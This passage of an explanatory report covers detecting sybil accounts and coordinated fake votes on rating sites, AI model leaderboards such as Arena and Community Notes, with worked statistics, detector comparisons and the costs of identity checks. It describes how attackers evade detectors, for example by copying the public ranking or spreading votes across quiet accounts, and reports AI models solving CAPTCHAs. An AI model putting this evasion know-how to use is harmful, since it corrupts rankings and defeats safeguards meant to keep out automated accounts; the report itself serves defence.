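| Ana | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Cara | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Dan | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.56 | 1.94 |
| Fake account | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.88 |

The honest users' average ratings for the four films are 3.75, 3, 3 and 1.75. The fake account differs from these by 1.75, 2, 2 and 3.25, so its deviation is 9/4 = 2.25, the highest in the table. If the attacker instead gives the three ordinary films their rounded averages of 4, 3 and 3, the differences are 0.25, 0, 0 and 3.25, and the deviation falls to 0.88. The fake account now looks more typical than Cara, and Dan, who is honest but has unusual tastes, looks the most suspicious, although the fake rating of the target is five stars in both cases.

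Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir (2005) proposed a version of this measure that divides each difference by the number of ratings the item has. This gives more weight to disagreements over items with few ratings, which attackers often target. It would not help in this table, where every film has five ratings, and on a real site it would make people who enjoy obscure films look more suspicious.

A second type of detector looks for profiles that resemble one another. It calculates how closely each account's ratings match those of its nearest neighbours, and flags groups that match too closely. This works against crude attacks because one program usually produces all the profiles from the same template, so their ratings agree in a way that real people's rarely do. In a simple bandwagon attack, for example, 50 accounts might all give five stars to the same few blockbusters and to the same unknown film.

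A careful attacker can make fake profiles harder to detect by their similarity. If the profiles cover different films, two of them may have only the target in common, and a correlation can't be calculated from a single shared rating. If the profiles stick to average ratings, they resemble each other mainly in the ways that ordinary users do. The detector then needs a lower similarity threshold to catch them, and it starts to flag honest people with conventional tastes.

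These results are relevant to Community Notes because its scoring formula comes from recommender systems. Selvam and colleagues trace it to a method made famous by a competition to improve Netflix's film predictions. The accounts in their simulated attack pretended to hold different views, so a search for accounts with similar opinions would have found little until they acted together.

### Evidence from ratings and evidence from links

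Some detectors begin with the result of the votes and look at the accounts afterwards. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, published a method of this type in September. It first examines a block of ratings without looking at who cast them:

d = W₁(H, R) − b

H is the distribution of ratings in the block, and R is the item's usual distribution. W₁ measures the distance between them as the average number of stars ratings would have to move to turn one into the other. Even honest ratings rarely match the usual distribution exactly, so the method subtracts b, the distance expected by chance.

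Suppose 80% of a product's ratings are normally five stars and 20% are one star. If a block of 30 contains only five-star ratings, one-fifth of the ratings have moved by four stars, so W₁ is 0.8. Subtracting the distance expected by chance, about 0.23, gives a d of 0.57. Every account in the block, honest or not, then receives 0.57 for each rating it cast there. Over many blocks, an honest account should receive both positive and negative values, while an account that repeatedly takes part in manipulation should build up a high total.

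Guo and colleagues tested this by adding invented accounts to real Amazon review histories. In one test, the accounts changed the ratings but did not repeatedly appear together. In another, they worked in fixed teams but did not change the ratings. The table gives the AUC for the method and for a detector that counts how often accounts review the same items.

| Test | Evidence from ratings | Evidence from links | Both combined |
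|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings changed, no fixed teams | 0.748 | 0.500 | – |
| Fixed teams, ratings unchanged | 0.500 | 1.000 | – |
| Mixture of the two | 0.624 | 0.750 | 0.874 |

Each detector was no better than guessing in the test that suited the other. Adding their standardised scores worked better on the mixture than either detector did alone, which is a good reason for an operator to collect both kinds of evidence. However, the researchers built each test so that one detector would have nothing to find. The fixed teams did not change any ratings, so they could equally have been friends with the same hobby. In a real attack, accounts would usually both change the ratings and leave some links, so the advantage of combining the detectors could be smaller.

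The method also needs accounts that appear repeatedly. When the researchers spread the same false ratings over accounts that each appeared once, the AUC against real reviewers was 0.500. With 16 appearances each, it rose to 0.797. But counting appearances gave an AUC of 0.998 once each account appeared twice, because few real reviewers did. In a search through about 1.68 million accounts, finding half of the planted ones meant inspecting 907 accounts when they were ranked by activity and 5,144 when they were ranked by rating evidence. The planted accounts were unusually active in this data, and an attacker who kept them quieter would remove the count's advantage. When Guo and colleagues compared accounts with identical activity, the count was useless and the rating evidence had an AUC of 0.744.

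Two further results suggest the method would be harder to use in practice. In the main test, replacing six of 30 ratings with five-star ratings raised the evidence by an average of 0.076. In later blocks that nobody had tampered with, the evidence averaged 0.104 because real opinions of the products had drifted. The experiment could allow for this drift by comparing each attacked block with an untouched copy of itself, but a site has no such copy. In a second test, on a narrower set of products, replacing only three ratings often brought the block closer to the product's usual distribution. The attackers then looked less suspicious than the honest accounts, with an AUC of 0.182.

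### Which signs suit AI feedback

On a leaderboard, a single account's deviation from other people's ratings is a weak sign of suspicious activity. The average user in the Arena log that Huang and colleagues studied cast 3.5 votes, and any one model appeared in about one battle in 65. Even an account that takes part in 100 battles will probably see the target model only once or twice. If honest voters prefer the target half the time, one in four of those who see it twice would choose it both times by chance.

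Biased voting is easier to detect across a group of accounts than in a single account. Suppose 50 accounts joined on the same afternoon from the same network, and each took part in 100 battles. Together they would have met the target about 75 times, and 70 votes for it would be almost impossible to explain by luck. The operator should choose the group by its devices and timing before looking at its votes. Otherwise, a search through enough combinations of honest accounts would eventually find one with lopsided votes.

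Even then, an unusual preference may be honest. Reka Core rose in the ranking when simulated users asked more questions in Hungarian, so a class of Hungarian students could have good reason to favour it, and they might also share a network. It would be fairer to compare them with other people who wrote in Hungarian than with everyone, but there may be very few such people. The same problem arises with specialist subjects such as tax law.

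The network of shared reviewers, the best single sign on Amazon, would probably not work on Arena. Amazon's reviewers choose what to buy, so if two products share reviewers, the same party may be paying for both sets of reviews. Arena chooses which models a visitor sees, and anyone who votes often enough will see nearly all of them. Each battle also has only one voter. Links between voters would have to come from shared devices, similar prompts or matching habits, and there is little published evidence on how well these work for votes.

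Community Notes is a better fit because contributors can choose which notes to rate. Someone who sold ratings to several clients would have a reason to reuse accounts, much as Amazon sellers reuse reviewers, so the same accounts would keep appearing together on unrelated notes. Regular contributors who follow the same news will also rate many of the same notes. An operator could reduce these false alarms by checking whether two accounts overlap more than other accounts with the same interests and time zone.

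Two users rarely rate the same chatbot answer, so the natural way to link accounts whose ratings train a chatbot is by the subject of the answers they rate. Looking for accounts that push the same unusual claim would catch a careless attacker with a few busy accounts. But if 100 accounts each cast one rating, none of them builds up a suspicious record. Guo and colleagues exclude such one-off accounts from their method, so the developer would have to rely on device and sign-up records, or limit how much the ratings on one subject can change the model.

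Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks also contain less information than star ratings. With only two options, the distance W₁ is just the change in the share of thumbs up. Guo and colleagues got some of their best detection results, with AUCs of 0.909 and 0.967, on an attack that changed the spread of star ratings without changing the average. A two-way vote cannot reveal such a change, because its average determines its whole distribution. Community Notes ratings, which have three options, contain only slightly more information.

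A lack of history is a problem for all of these systems. When Guo and colleagues cut the number of past reviews per product from 120 to 60, the AUC fell from 0.744 to 0.618, and they recommend giving no score when there is too little history. A newly launched model has no record of how often people prefer it, and on X, more than half of the notes waiting for a decision have fewer than ten ratings. An attacker also needs the fewest votes in these cases. Until enough honest votes arrive, the operator has to depend mostly on account, device and timing signs, which can be available from the first vote but also flag many honest new users.

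## Setting the threshold for a check

Weak warning signs can be useful, but the operator has to decide how suspicious an account must look before checking it. The right threshold depends on how common sybil accounts are, how much a check burdens honest people, and how much damage a missed sybil account could do.

### Why most flags fall on honest people

Suppose a site has 100,000 accounts, 1% of which are sybil accounts (all numbers in this example are invented). Its detector flags 80% of the sybil accounts and 2% of the honest ones. When the site asks for an identity check, 10% of honest people leave and 30% of sybil accounts pass.

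The detector flags one in 50 honest accounts, but honest accounts outnumber sybil accounts 99 to 1. It therefore flags 1,980 honest accounts and 800 sybil accounts, so only 29% of the 2,780 flagged accounts are sybils.

| Policy | Accounts checked | Honest contributors lost | Sybil accounts remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check flagged accounts | 2,780 | 198 | 440 |
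| Check everybody | 100,000 | 9,900 | 300 |
| Check flagged accounts after attackers adapt | 2,180 | 198 | 860 |

Of the 440 sybil accounts that survive selective checks, 200 were missed by the detector and 240 passed the check. Checking everybody would remove another 140 but drive away another 9,702 honest people, or about 69 for each extra sybil account removed. Selective checks drive away about one honest person for every three sybil accounts they remove.

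In the last row, attackers have learned to look ordinary and the detector catches only 20% of them. The site still loses 198 honest contributors but removes 140 sybil accounts instead of 560. A drop this large is realistic. When Min and colleagues tested a detector of dishonest voters on simulated attackers, its detection rate fell to 20% once the attackers adapted, and the attackers kept more than 85% of their gain in rank.

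### A rule for whom to check

The same reasoning applies to a single account. Let p be the probability that it is a sybil account, a the share of honest people who abandon the check, and s the share of sybil accounts that pass it. V is the value of keeping an honest contributor, and B is the harm prevented by removing a sybil account. A check then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a × V and an expected benefit of p × (1 − s) × B. The benefit is larger when:

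p / (1 − p) > aV / ((1 − s)B)

With the invented rates of 10% and 30%, the threshold depends only on how B compares with V.

| Harm prevented (B), relative to the value of an honest contributor (V) | Check the account if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 22% |
| Equal | 12.5% |
| 10 times as large | 1.4% |
| 100 times as large | 0.14% |

In the example, a flagged account has a p of 29%, so a check is worthwhile in every row. An unflagged account has a p of about 0.2%, so checking every account makes sense only in the last row.

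To estimate p, the operator multiplies the odds before the flag by the strength of the evidence. One account in 100 is a sybil account, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. A sybil account is 40 times as likely as an honest one to be flagged (80% against 2%), which raises the odds to 40 to 99, a probability of 29%. If only one account in 100,000 were a sybil account, as might be true of a large chatbot service, the same flag would give odds of about 1 to 2,500. A check would then be worthwhile only if removing one sybil account were worth more than keeping about 357 honest contributors.

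The rule treats attackers' behaviour as fixed, which can be misleading. After the attackers adapt, p for a flagged account is only 9%. If B equals V, that is below the 12.5% threshold, so under the rule the operator should stop checking. But the attackers could then return to their easier, cruder methods. The operator would do better to look for new warning signs and keep some of the old checks as a deterrent.

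B also varies between accounts. An account with 300 votes can do more damage than one with three, so it should have a lower threshold. The harm doesn't always fall in proportion to the number of accounts removed. In the example, 440 attacking accounts remain after the checks. This defeats an attack that needs 500 accounts, but if the attack needs only 400, the site has lost 198 honest people without stopping it.

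### When the threshold should fall

A false vote matters more when the ranking is close. If the 440 surviving accounts each cast one vote for the weaker of two models, they can overturn a lead of 200 votes but not one of 2,000. B is therefore much larger when the lead is 200, and the operator should then check even accounts that look only mildly suspicious.

An operator can see from its own leaderboard where this risk is greatest. Fleisig and colleagues looked for the features that made a model easy to promote through strategic voting. The best predictor was the number of models scoring up to 50 points above it, because a small gain can take a model past several close neighbours. Some rankings are also easier to change than others. The Decoder reports that removing 0.003% of the ratings can be enough to change the top model, whereas on MT-bench, another source of model comparisons, it took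 2.74%.

New models need similar care because they have few votes. If Arena collected votes on a model before its public release, it labels the model's score preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Stricter checks would make sense during this period, since the site could finish them before removing the label.

A chatbot developer needs to catch bad ratings before the next training run, because removing their effect afterwards may mean retraining. Early in the training cycle, the developer can wait for more evidence about a mildly suspicious account, but shortly before the run there is no time to wait. The threshold should therefore fall as the run approaches, but early enough for honest people to answer a verification request.

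Launches and close contests also attract honest newcomers. If honest new accounts double in number while sybil accounts stay constant, p roughly halves for a typical new account. That offsets part of the rise in B, so a surge in traffic is not by itself a reason to check more people.

### Testing a voter's history

The rule needs an estimate of p, and a voter's past choices are one source of evidence. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues proposed a test that measures how unusual a voter's whole record would be for an ordinary user:

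T = −2 × ln(∏ᵢ Pr(xᵢ | honest))

Here xᵢ is the voter's i-th choice, and Pr(xᵢ | honest) is how often ordinary users make that choice, estimated from past votes. The product of these probabilities is the chance that an ordinary user would produce exactly this record, and a higher T means a less likely record. The site then simulates many ordinary voters and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high.

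Suppose a model normally wins 40% of its battles. An ordinary user would vote for it five times out of five with probability 0.4⁵, or 1.02%, so an account that did this would narrowly avoid a flag. A sixth consecutive vote for the model would lower the probability to 0.41% and trigger a flag. Three votes out of three have a probability of 6.4%, far above the threshold, so most Arena users, who cast only a few votes, have too short a record for this test.

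The test also misses accounts that always vote for a popular model. If the model normally wins 60% of its battles, always voting for it is the most likely single record, so T is as low as it can be. The operator could catch these accounts by also flagging those that agree with the majority too consistently. Ten votes out of ten for such a model would have a probability of only 0.6%.

By design, the test wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary voters, which would be 990 people in the invented example. In practice the number would probably be higher, because the calculation assumes that honest voters all have the same preferences.

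Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who always voted for the target and chose at random in other battles. The test could identify this attacker because the random votes didn't match what honest users prefer. But the attacker easily escaped detection by following the public ranking in those battles instead. The ranking summarises honest users' preferences, so most of the attacker's votes looked like theirs.

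The researchers don't expect any such test to stop a rich attacker, who could hire many people to cast votes that look legitimate. Instead, they measure how many dishonest votes an account can cast before the test flags it.

### Publishing a slightly wrong ranking

Huang and colleagues suggested that a site could catch attackers who copy its ranking by adding random noise to the scores before publishing them. Someone who relies on the published scores will then vote in a way that fits them better than the true ones. The site can measure this with a likelihood ratio:

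Λ = Pr(votes | published scores) / Pr(votes | true scores)

If the site knows both sets of probabilities, no other test catches more of these attackers at the same false positive rate. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles, but the published scores show a tie. An attacker who copies those scores splits the votes evenly. Each vote for B multiplies Λ by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and each vote for A multiplies it by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Λ is about 7.7 after 100 votes and reaches 100 after about 226 votes.

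However, a 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point lead on Arena's scale, and hiding a lead that large would seriously mislead readers. If the site hid a ten-point lead instead, Λ would need about 11,000 votes to reach 100. Slight noise therefore helps little against a single account, although the site could pool the votes of many accounts that copied the same scores. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, more noise likewise improved detection but moved models further from their true ranks.

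Even a small distortion would be awkward for Arena, whose main product is an accurate ranking. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can audit the leaderboard. An auditor might notice that the scores were wrong, and an attacker could use the same data to estimate the true scores.

### Single accounts, running totals and groups

A test of one account's complete record is simple, but votes arrive over time and the operator will want to act before an attack is over. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the site's statistical methods, describes a test that keeps a running total for each network address. For each vote it calculates pᵢ, which is roughly the share of earlier ratings of the same two models that were at least as high as the new one. A higher rating favours one particular model of the pair. After j votes, the total is:

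Mⱼ = −2 × Σ ln(pᵢ)

The site flags the user if the total exceeds a limit that rises with the number of votes. At the stricter of the paper's two settings, ten votes with a pᵢ of 0.2 add up to 32.2, below the limit of 35.0, while twenty such votes add up to 64.4, above the limit of 60.4. The site can therefore detect a weak preference after twenty votes that it would not have detected after ten.

Repeated testing produces more false alarms. If an honest account goes through five independent tests at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With 20 tests it is 18%, and with 100 it is 63%. Tests of the same growing record share data, so the true figures are lower. Even so, if the site tests the record after every vote, an honest person who keeps voting will almost certainly trigger a false alarm eventually.

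*Chatbot Arena* limits this problem by testing at only five points among a user's first 100 votes and allowing one-fifth of the permitted false positive rate at each. It chooses the points at random so that users cannot plan around them. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing models' answers to scientific questions, uses the same approach.

*Chatbot Arena* reports a trial of the test on 25 normal users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" sent 100 times. The last two columns apply its results to the invented site with 1,000 sybil accounts and 99,000 honest ones.

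| Permitted false positive rate | Anomalous users flagged | Normal users flagged | Sybil accounts flagged on the invented site | Honest accounts flagged on the invented site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 520 | 3,960 |
| 30% | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 840 | 31,680 |

Moving to the looser setting would flag 320 more sybil accounts and 27,720 more honest ones. At the invented abandonment and pass rates, this would remove 224 more sybil accounts and lose 2,772 more honest people, or about 12 for each sybil account removed. This is worthwhile only if B is more than 12 times V. These figures are very rough, because one false alarm among 25 people is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 20%. The anomalous users were also mostly careless or spamming, and a deliberate attacker might be harder to catch.

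With another family of methods, an operator can test after every vote without accumulating false alarms. The likelihood ratio Λ has this property. If the site knows the true probabilities, the chance that an honest account's Λ ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how often the site tests it. *Chatbot Arena* recommends research on such methods, but the versions tried in the paper caught too few anomalous users.

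Pooling a group's votes can make manipulation much easier to detect. Suppose honest voters choose a model half the time, and each of 20 sybil accounts chooses it in seven of its ten votes. An honest voter would choose it at least that often 17% of the time by chance, so no single account looks suspicious. Together, the accounts chose the model in 140 of 200 votes, and honest voters would reach that total by chance about once in 100 million times.

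The operator has to allow for the number of groups it tests. If it tests 10,000 honest groups of 20 accounts at the 1% level, it will wrongly flag about 100 groups, containing up to 2,000 people. Dividing the 1% by 10,000 gives a limit of one in a million for each group, which the sybil group in the example would still fail by a wide margin. The operator can therefore set very strict limits for group tests, and it needs to because each mistake affects many people.

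Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose votes always help the same model, including votes in battles between other models. The operator doesn't know which model an attacker is promoting, so it has to test all of them, about 300 on the live site. If an honest vote is equally likely to help or hurt any given model, the chance that ten votes all help a particular model is 1 in 1,024. Across 300 models, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 29% with ten votes, but it falls below 0.03% with 20. The researchers warn that manipulation remains hard to detect if an attacker spreads it over a group or mixes it with honest votes.

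Votes can also be grouped by time. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) recommends looking for sudden increases in votes that favour particular models, along with signs of coordination. This could catch an attack in which each account votes only once, but a product launch can cause the same increase. An operator could use the increase to select accounts for a closer look, then use other evidence to decide which of them to check.

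### How often login checks interrupt honest users

Studies of login security have measured the trade-off between catching attackers and disturbing honest users. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, studied 780 users of a website for medical students. Wiefling and colleagues later repeated the analysis on a much larger service in the Telenor study. Both studies used the scoring formula developed with LinkedIn data and replayed real logins to see how often a site would have asked for more proof of identity.

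The table shows how often the median user with 12 earlier logins would have faced a check. The attackers in these simulations knew the victim's password and imitated the victim's location and browser.

| Share of attacks blocked | Telenor | Student website |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Every 1.5 logins | Every 2.4 logins |
| 99.5% | Every 2.4 logins | Every 6 logins |
| 99% | Every 4 logins | Every 12 logins |
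| 98% | Every 6 logins | Every 12 logins |
| 90% | Every 12 logins | Never |

On Telenor's service, blocking the last 1.9 percentage points of attacks made checks four times as frequent. The student website needed fewer checks, so an operator can't simply copy a threshold from another site.

Catching attackers who closely resemble their victims requires much more frequent checks. The Telenor data included 87 real account takeovers. Detecting 78% of them required checking the median user at every sixth login, while detecting 90% required checking at every login. The same problem would arise on a leaderboard if sybil accounts learned to vote almost exactly like honest users.

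Occasional users also faced more checks, because their devices and network addresses were more likely to have changed since their last visit. With the system set to block 99% of targeted attacks, the average daily user had to confirm their identity at every fourth login, but people who logged in weekly or less often had to do so almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues recommend that services with many infrequent users accept blocking a smaller share of attacks, and most leaderboard voters are infrequent users.

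Some scores make it hard to set a sensible threshold. The student study also tested a simpler method that counts how many features of a login have appeared before. A tiny change in its threshold cut the share of attacks blocked from 98% to 75%, because the score had only a few possible values and many attacks shared the same one. In the Telenor study, a similarly small change lowered protection against one kind of attacker from 96% to 53%. Protection under the LinkedIn formula changed much more gradually. An operator that simply counts warning signs could have the same problem, with every available threshold checking either too few people or too many.

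These figures cannot be used to set a threshold for votes, but they show that an operator should test several thresholds on its own past activity before choosing one, and should look at the results for new and occasional contributors separately.

### Auditing accounts that raised no suspicion

Replaying past activity shows how many people a threshold would disturb, but not how many sybil accounts the detector misses. In the invented example, flagged sybil accounts fall from 800 to 200 after the attackers adapt, although the total number of sybil accounts hasn't changed. An operator who looks only at flagged accounts could easily conclude that the attack is fading.

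A random sample of unflagged accounts can correct this impression. After the attackers adapt, there are 97,820 unflagged accounts, of which 800 are sybil accounts. A sample of 1,000 would contain about eight of them. If staff examine the sample closely and find eight, they can estimate the total:

8 / 1,000 × 97,820 ≈ 783

With so few cases, the 95% range is wide, from roughly 340 to 1,540. If a similar review confirms 200 sybil accounts among the flagged ones, the estimated catch rate is 200 / (200 + 783), or 20%, with a range of about 11% to 37%. That is enough to show that the detector no longer catches 80%. If the staff had found no sybil accounts in the sample, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 300 remained.

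An ordinary identity check would be a poor way to conduct this audit. Of the 992 honest people in the sample, about 99 would abandon it, while only five or six of the eight sybil accounts would fail. The operator couldn't tell the two groups apart among the roughly 105 accounts that had not passed, and the audit would have driven away half as many honest people as all the checks on flagged accounts had. The audit needs positive evidence, such as two accounts that share a phone number or payment card, and staff should start with records the site already holds.

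An operator can sample some accounts at a higher rate than others, such as one in ten of those just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each sybil account found would then count as ten in the first group and as 1,000 in the second. The operator could also sample votes at random instead of accounts to estimate the share of votes that are false. That share is often more useful, since a few busy accounts can cast most of the false votes.

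Random audits can also catch attackers who have learned to avoid every known warning sign. If the site examines 1% of unflagged accounts, an attacker with 100 of them has a 63% chance of having at least one examined. Staff can then look for other accounts with the same devices or payment details. They should leave these linked accounts out of the estimate because they were not chosen at random.

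## Choosing the identity check

The last section's example used made-up rates, with 10% of honest people abandoning the check and 30% of sybil accounts passing it. The real rates depend on what the operator asks for, and the common checks also prove different things.

| Check | What passing shows | Cost to an attacker | Effort for an honest user | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | From nothing to a few cents | Up to about half a minute | Browser and behaviour data |
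| Email or social login | Possession of another account | Very little, unless that account must be old | A few seconds | An email address or profile |
| Code sent to a phone | Access to a number, perhaps for a few minutes | About $0.08 to $5, depending on the country | A minute, and a phone | A phone number, often linked to a name |
| Passkey or fingerprint | Probably that a person is present with a device | A few seconds of work per account | A few seconds on a device that supports it | Almost nothing, since the fingerprint stays on the device |
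| Personhood credential | A distinct person, if the issuer did its job | Finding another real person to take part | One enrolment, perhaps in person, then seconds | Documents or body measurements to the issuer, a pseudonym to the site |
| Government document with a live face | A legal identity | A forged or rented identity | Several minutes, and a valid document | Name, birthdate and face, at least to the company that checks them |

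To resist sybil attacks, a voting site most needs proof of uniqueness, which shows that a person has no other account. Only personhood credentials and government documents come close to providing it, and they are also the most burdensome checks for honest people.

### CAPTCHAs against current AI

A CAPTCHA is useful only while it is easy for people and hard for software. Many puzzles still met that standard in May 2025. People solved 93.3% of those in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a collection of 20 modern types, and every AI model tested did much worse. In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that leading models solved simple picture puzzles every time and a harder grid puzzle 80–90% of the time. In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA in *HLL*, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90%.

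An attacker can pass a common CAPTCHA without a leading model. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) ran free image-recognition software on an ordinary laptop against Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, and passed 92.6% of 500 real sessions. The software solved 58% of one kind of puzzle and 43.5% of the other. The session pass rate is probably higher because of repeated tries, since three independent tries at 58% each would give at least one success 92.6% of the time. An earlier solver cited in the paper used a paid model and solved 60.7% of challenges across 26 types at $0.024 each.

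reCAPTCHA is itself a suspicion-based check. It scores each visitor's browser, cookies and history, lets trusted visitors through with a click, and shows image puzzles to the rest. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used fresh browsers with no history so that they would always get the puzzles. The visitors that Google trusts least therefore face a test that free software usually passes.

Researchers are designing new puzzles to restore the gap between people and AI agents. In February, the agents that Liu and colleagues tested each solved fewer than 10% of the team's new puzzles, while people solved nearly all of them. In November, *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 puzzles about three-dimensional scenes, some of which require moving objects around. People solved 94.1%, taking 33 seconds on average, and GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%. Its score on one set of the puzzles rose to 83.2%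 at the highest reasoning setting. The people tested were three of the paper's authors, so the public might do worse, although these three had not built the puzzles.

Training also helps the attacker. Ding and colleagues raised a small open model's accuracy from 1.6% to 33.1% by training it on 55,000 solved examples. But they had the puzzle generator and its solutions, which an attacker would have to reconstruct.

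Puzzles that are hard for software can also be hard for people. *GestaltBench* (2026) compared seven people with three models on puzzles that require seeing a whole shape in scattered fragments. The people succeeded 66% of the time and the models 21%, but the people managed only 32% on one type of puzzle, and the models did better than the people on another.

Another approach is to check how the visitor solves the puzzle. Song and colleagues accepted an answer only if the clicks and drags leading to it were consistent with actually solving the puzzle. On the eight puzzle types that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model's was 45%. Those rates would slow an attacker down, but the best model would still pass nearly half the time.

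Even if no software could solve a CAPTCHA, an attacker could cheaply hire people to do it. At the wage Selvam and colleagues assumed for Community Notes, five cents for ten seconds, a puzzle that takes 33 seconds would cost about 17 cents to solve. A CAPTCHA can therefore stop a crude script, but it does little against an attacker who can pay people to solve it.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

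An email link or a "sign in with" button shows that the visitor controls an account with another company. The check then relies on that company to limit how many accounts one person can open, and most email providers allow many. Requiring the account to be a minimum age, like the 30 days that TTS Arena requires, mainly forces an attacker to plan ahead.

Phone numbers are scarcer and have a market price. Sellers with racks of SIM cards receive the verification text for a customer and pass on the code. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from the University of Cambridge, describes an index that tracks these prices daily for more than 500 platforms. The underlying paper, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries.

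| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification, July 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules explain the high prices in Japan and Australia. Prices also differ by platform. The global average is $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

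When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms recognise and block virtual numbers, which businesses can buy in bulk, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any customer's. An operator that blocks virtual numbers can therefore make the check several times more expensive for attackers to pass without asking anything more of most honest users.

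High phone number prices in one country deter attackers only if they have to use that country's numbers. Before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see the country code. The researchers found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered cheaply in one country can post about another. Attackers can likewise use cheap foreign numbers on a leaderboard open to every country, unless it blocks the countries where numbers are cheap, which would also exclude the honest people who live there.

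Selvam and colleagues allowed $3 a month for a Community Notes phone number, well above the ten cents this index lists for X. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Community Notes contributors need a number from a trusted carrier, while the index gives the price of a single code.

### What Google's login checks stopped

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), a Google paper, is the largest study of selective checks. It covers more than 350,000 attempts to hijack accounts and 1.2 million checks shown to legitimate users. The data date from 2017 and 2018, so the results for bots are out of date, but few other studies measure both how well checks stop hijackers and how they affect legitimate users. The figures for legitimate users in this table come from people on a device or network that Google already recognized.

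| Check | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Honest users who passed | Honest users who gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 35% | 44% |
| Code texted to the owner's phone | 100% | 96% | 45% | 25% |
| Code sent to the owner's backup email | 100% | 92% | 22% | 56% |
| Type the owner's backup email address | 73% | 68% | 48% | 35% |
| Code texted to any phone | 100% | 45% | 43% | 45% |

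The first four checks would not stop sybil accounts, because the attacker owns them. The fair comparison is with the code texted to any phone, which more than half of the phishers got past. The bots of 2018 failed that check every time, but their operators could now rent a phone number for a few cents.

The honest users did better than the table suggests. In this experiment they could skip the check after five seconds and reach their account whatever they answered, and the rest of those who didn't pass mostly skipped or made a mistake. In ordinary use, 97% of people got into their accounts within a short time. But they wanted their email, whereas a leaderboard voter can close the page, so the experiment may be the better guide to how voters would behave.

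When Google checked people because their device was unfamiliar, 34% gave up when asked for a code sent to any phone. If 34% of honest voters also gave up and 90% of sybil accounts passed using rented numbers, the check would often do more harm than good. By the rule in the last section, checking an account with a 29% chance of being a sybil would make sense only if removing a sybil were worth more than keeping eight honest contributors. Under the invented rates, where 10% of honest voters gave up and 30% of sybils passed, removing a sybil had to be worth only about a third as much as keeping one honest contributor.

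### A person is present, but which person?

A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password. A phone, computer or password manager stores it, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The fingerprint never leaves the device, and the site receives only proof that the right key was used.

This protects privacy very well, but it also prevents the site from checking that a person has only one account. Someone with forty accounts can create forty passkeys on the same phone and unlock them all with the same thumb. The site receives forty different keys and no fingerprints to compare. At ten seconds each, one person could unlock passkeys for the 2,060 accounts in the leaderboard example in under six hours, for about $103 in wages.

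A passkey is also only moderate evidence that a person is present. A reader comment under Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) pointed out that passkeys are much like the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and were not designed to prove that a human is involved. A site can accept only devices from certain makers, but this excludes people with other devices and still lets one person verify many accounts.

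### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a way to prove uniqueness without giving up anonymity in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, which could be a government or a private body, first makes sure that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential, without revealing which one. The two basic requirements are that an issuer limits each person to one credential, and that neither the issuer nor the websites can connect what a person does on different sites.

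A site can still detect duplicate accounts if the software creates a separate pseudonym for each site and reuses it whenever the person verifies there. If someone verified forty accounts on a leaderboard, all forty would have the same pseudonym. A forum would receive an unrelated pseudonym for that person, so the two sites couldn't use the pseudonyms to link the person's accounts.

How well a credential limits each person to one account depends on the issuer. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers that don't coordinate, one person may be able to get five. People can also lend or rent out a credential, as they already do with accounts on the annotation platform Outlier. An attacker still has to recruit a real person for every extra account, which is much harder than buying SIM cards, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for what that costs.

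World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, is the best-known working system of this type. It enrols people with the Orb, a device that photographs their eyes, and checks that they haven't enrolled before. In 2025 Match Group, which owns Tinder, announced a trial of it with Tinder users in Japan. A voting site that relied on World ID alone would lose everybody who lives far from an Orb or doesn't want an eye scan.

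### Documents and live faces

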